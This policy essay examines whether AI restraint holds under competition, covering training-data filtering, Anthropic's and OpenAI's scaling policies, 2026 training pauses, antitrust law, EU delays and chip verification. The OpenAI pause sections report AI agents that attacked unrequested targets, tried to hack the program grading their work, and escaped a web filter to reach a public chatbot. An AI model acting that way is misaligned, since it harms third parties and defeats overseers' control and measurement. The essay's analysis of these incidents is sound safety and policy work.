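Filtering is the only one of these methods that might remove a dangerous ability from a general model, but published experiments have not settled whether it would do so reliably in the most capable models. Researchers could test this by training pairs of models that differ only in whether one subject was removed from the training data. They would need pairs of several sizes, up to nearly the size of the leading models. Both models in each pair should also go through the same reinforcement learning, because a model that reasons well might work out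 facts it never read.

Attackers would then get a fixed budget to restore the missing ability with documents, a search engine or further training. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as success. For instance, they might require that restoring the ability take at least half the resources needed to teach it to a similar model from scratch.

Software flaws would be the hardest and most useful subject to test. Developers could remove text about exploiting flaws from a model's training data, keep text about repairing them, and test both skills. If skill at exploiting flaws fell sharply while skill at repairing them hardly changed, the two would be separable. If both fell together, societies could not refuse one without losing the other, so they would have to control who uses the ability.

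Filtering also has to affect what people can do. Researchers could test this by setting three groups of novices the same simulated task, giving one group a filtered model and a search engine, another an unfiltered model and a search engine, and the third only the search engine. If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third, the filter would have withheld nothing that helped with the task. The researchers would need about 100 novices in each group, five times as many as in the earlier example, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 10 to 25 per cent.

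## Have limits on AI held among competing companies and states?

Even if developers learned to remove one dangerous ability from a model, they would have to do without it while their rivals kept it. AI companies have promised restraint since 2023. In 2026 several of those promises came under pressure, and governments had to decide whether to slow down too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which matched levels of capability with safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, regardless of what other companies did.

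Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Some of Anthropic's (2026) reasons had little to do with rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Some safeguards for future models were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness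 and growth.

According to the policy's introduction, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI lab's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic correctly replies that it always meant to revise the policy as it learned more, but a promise to pause is useful mainly if it still binds the company when pausing would hurt the company.

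The pledge did not hold, because Anthropic changed the rule itself. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, "has not yet arisen", so it acted in anticipation of a contest. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, and it closely fits Allan Dafoe's theory of competition. Competition was not the only cause, though, since ambiguous tests and unattainable security would have been problems even for a company with no rivals.

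A less expensive part of the old policy lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters on its models' inputs and outputs. It says the cost was reasonable, and it has promised to maintain or improve these protections. The limit on genetically modified crops that survived was also inexpensive to keep.

Anthropic also still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation that people who fear a race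 worry about most.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules partly conditional on what competitors did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements.

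OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

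Such a clause can support restraint, because a company that expects its rivals to follow gains less by being the first to drop a safeguard. It can also lower standards step by step if each company uses the previous company's release to justify lowering its own. When the framework came under pressure in the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down as its rules required.

### Pauses that ended within weeks

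In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

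On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, try to break into them and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones, and delayed much of the work on Astra until it had more secure systems. The new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

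By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards, and a later version is now among the strongest public models. The company delayed a dangerous capability and put conditions on it, but did not refuse it.

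Another agent escaped on 20 September. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

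ChatGPT stayed available to the public, and OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The pause ended on 1 October. Frontier training has since resumed without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

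OpenAI obeyed its own rules in these months, at what it called "great cost", while competing hard with Anthropic and Google. Companies can evidently stop without waiting for rivals. The August measures only partly worked, since an agent got out again about a month after OpenAI described them. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers may be sued and lose customers.

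On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It is too early to know whether either measure will hold.

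METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how far a company falls behind during such a pause. If a company made no progress while its rivals kept up that pace, their models could do tasks about 9 per cent longer after two weeks, 30 per cent longer after six weeks and ten times as long after a year. Short safety pauses are therefore a weak test of the prediction that unilateral limits will not last, and no company in these episodes refused a capability for a year while its rivals sold it.

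### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could agree on how fast development should go.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

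His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

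Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position in November by proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. It also calls for limits on how fast AI can improve itself and the most advanced models can progress. It suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, which may reflect how much restraint the company thinks it can sustain alone.

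David Sacks, who had already accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would serve the leading companies. OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the requirements should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups. That would partly answer Sacks's objection, although if everyone had to wait the same length of time, the leading companies could still keep their current order. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it isn't evidence that waiting is a bad idea.

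Lehane also said that OpenAI would work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". In late November OpenAI proposed shared limits based on perplexity. These statements make legislation easier to imagine but are not yet limits. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and do not specify when developers must stop.

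### Why competition law matters

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because their customers would then pay more or get worse products. A company can slow its AI development on its own, but two companies that agree to do so may be forming an illegal cartel, even if they are worried about safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

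On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are not usually enough. Companies are also generally free to lobby for laws, even ones that would reduce competition. The suit may well fail, but a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so companies' lawyers have reason to be cautious even about conversations with competitors.

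Antitrust law discourages companies from giving each other the assurance that would resolve a trust dilemma. They can still make unilateral promises, which the theory of competition predicts will fail, or ask for a law that binds everyone. Amodei said in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow waiver. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because sharing a method for detecting rogue agents carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to release models before a certain date.

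### Europe postpones some of its rules

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of its AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would apply by December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices would apply by August 2028, a year later than planned. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments both backed later dates.

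The Commission's direct reason for the delay was that the technical standards needed for companies to comply were not ready. But it included the delay in a package whose stated aims were to simplify digital law and make Europe more competitive. Still, the missing standards would have caused trouble even without foreign rivals.

This episode only partly fits the theory. The EU weakened the rules under pressure, but it postponed them rather than repealing them. It kept its bans on particular uses, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models as planned. Those powers survived even though rivalry is fiercest in general-purpose models, where one might expect competition to defeat regulation first. Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, however, so Europe gives up less of its own industry by regulating them.

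### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, Trump agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House also announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Soon afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). He said others wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot".

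The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should be "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Neither country announced that it would forgo a capability or accept inspections, so there is no limit yet for either to keep or break.

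Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that Amodei's domestic plan is inadequate because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

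Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His plan also depends on keeping a lead over China, so the disagreement over a pause is largely about how much time safety research needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

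### Verification before restraint

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires states to verify each other's compliance, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The paper examines what governments must do now to be able to impose a halt later, but does not call for an immediate one.

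Under the agreement Barnett considers, states would ban training that used more than a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and let other states check that they comply. People could keep using existing models. Barnett concentrates on training because it is easier to police than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Deleting a dangerous model afterwards would not reassure anyone, because training leaves many copies and nobody knows how to prove they are all gone.

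A fixed limit on computing would become less effective as training methods improve. Estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls range from threefold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then after three years at the slower rate about 3,700 chips could train it in the same time, and at the faster rate a single chip would be enough. Barnett therefore expects that governments would have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. They might have to interview researchers regularly to check compliance.

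Governments would first need to know where the chips are. Barnett wants them to identify existing stockpiles, prevent smuggling and require new chips to report their location. They should also keep chip manufacturing concentrated, since a few factories are easier to watch than many. Engineers would have to develop monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use and withstand tampering by a hostile state, which today's prototypes cannot reliably do. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents to their governments, and the United States and China would have to trust each other enough to accept mutual inspection.

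Barnett thinks a government's refusal of inspections can be reversed, but that advances in training methods are almost impossible to reverse. This is a good reason to prepare early, even for people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary. The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But nuclear missiles have no civilian use, whereas AI chips run ordinary businesses and may also sit in secret military data centres. Barnett describes the early steps as relatively inexpensive. That seems right for reporting and diplomacy, but less so for the proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would make them rent computing from large companies instead.

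The promise by the United States and China to share information is a small first diplomatic step. American export controls already help keep chip manufacturing concentrated, but their main purpose is to preserve a lead over China. China could therefore refuse inspections, much as the Soviet Union rejected the postwar plan for nuclear control.
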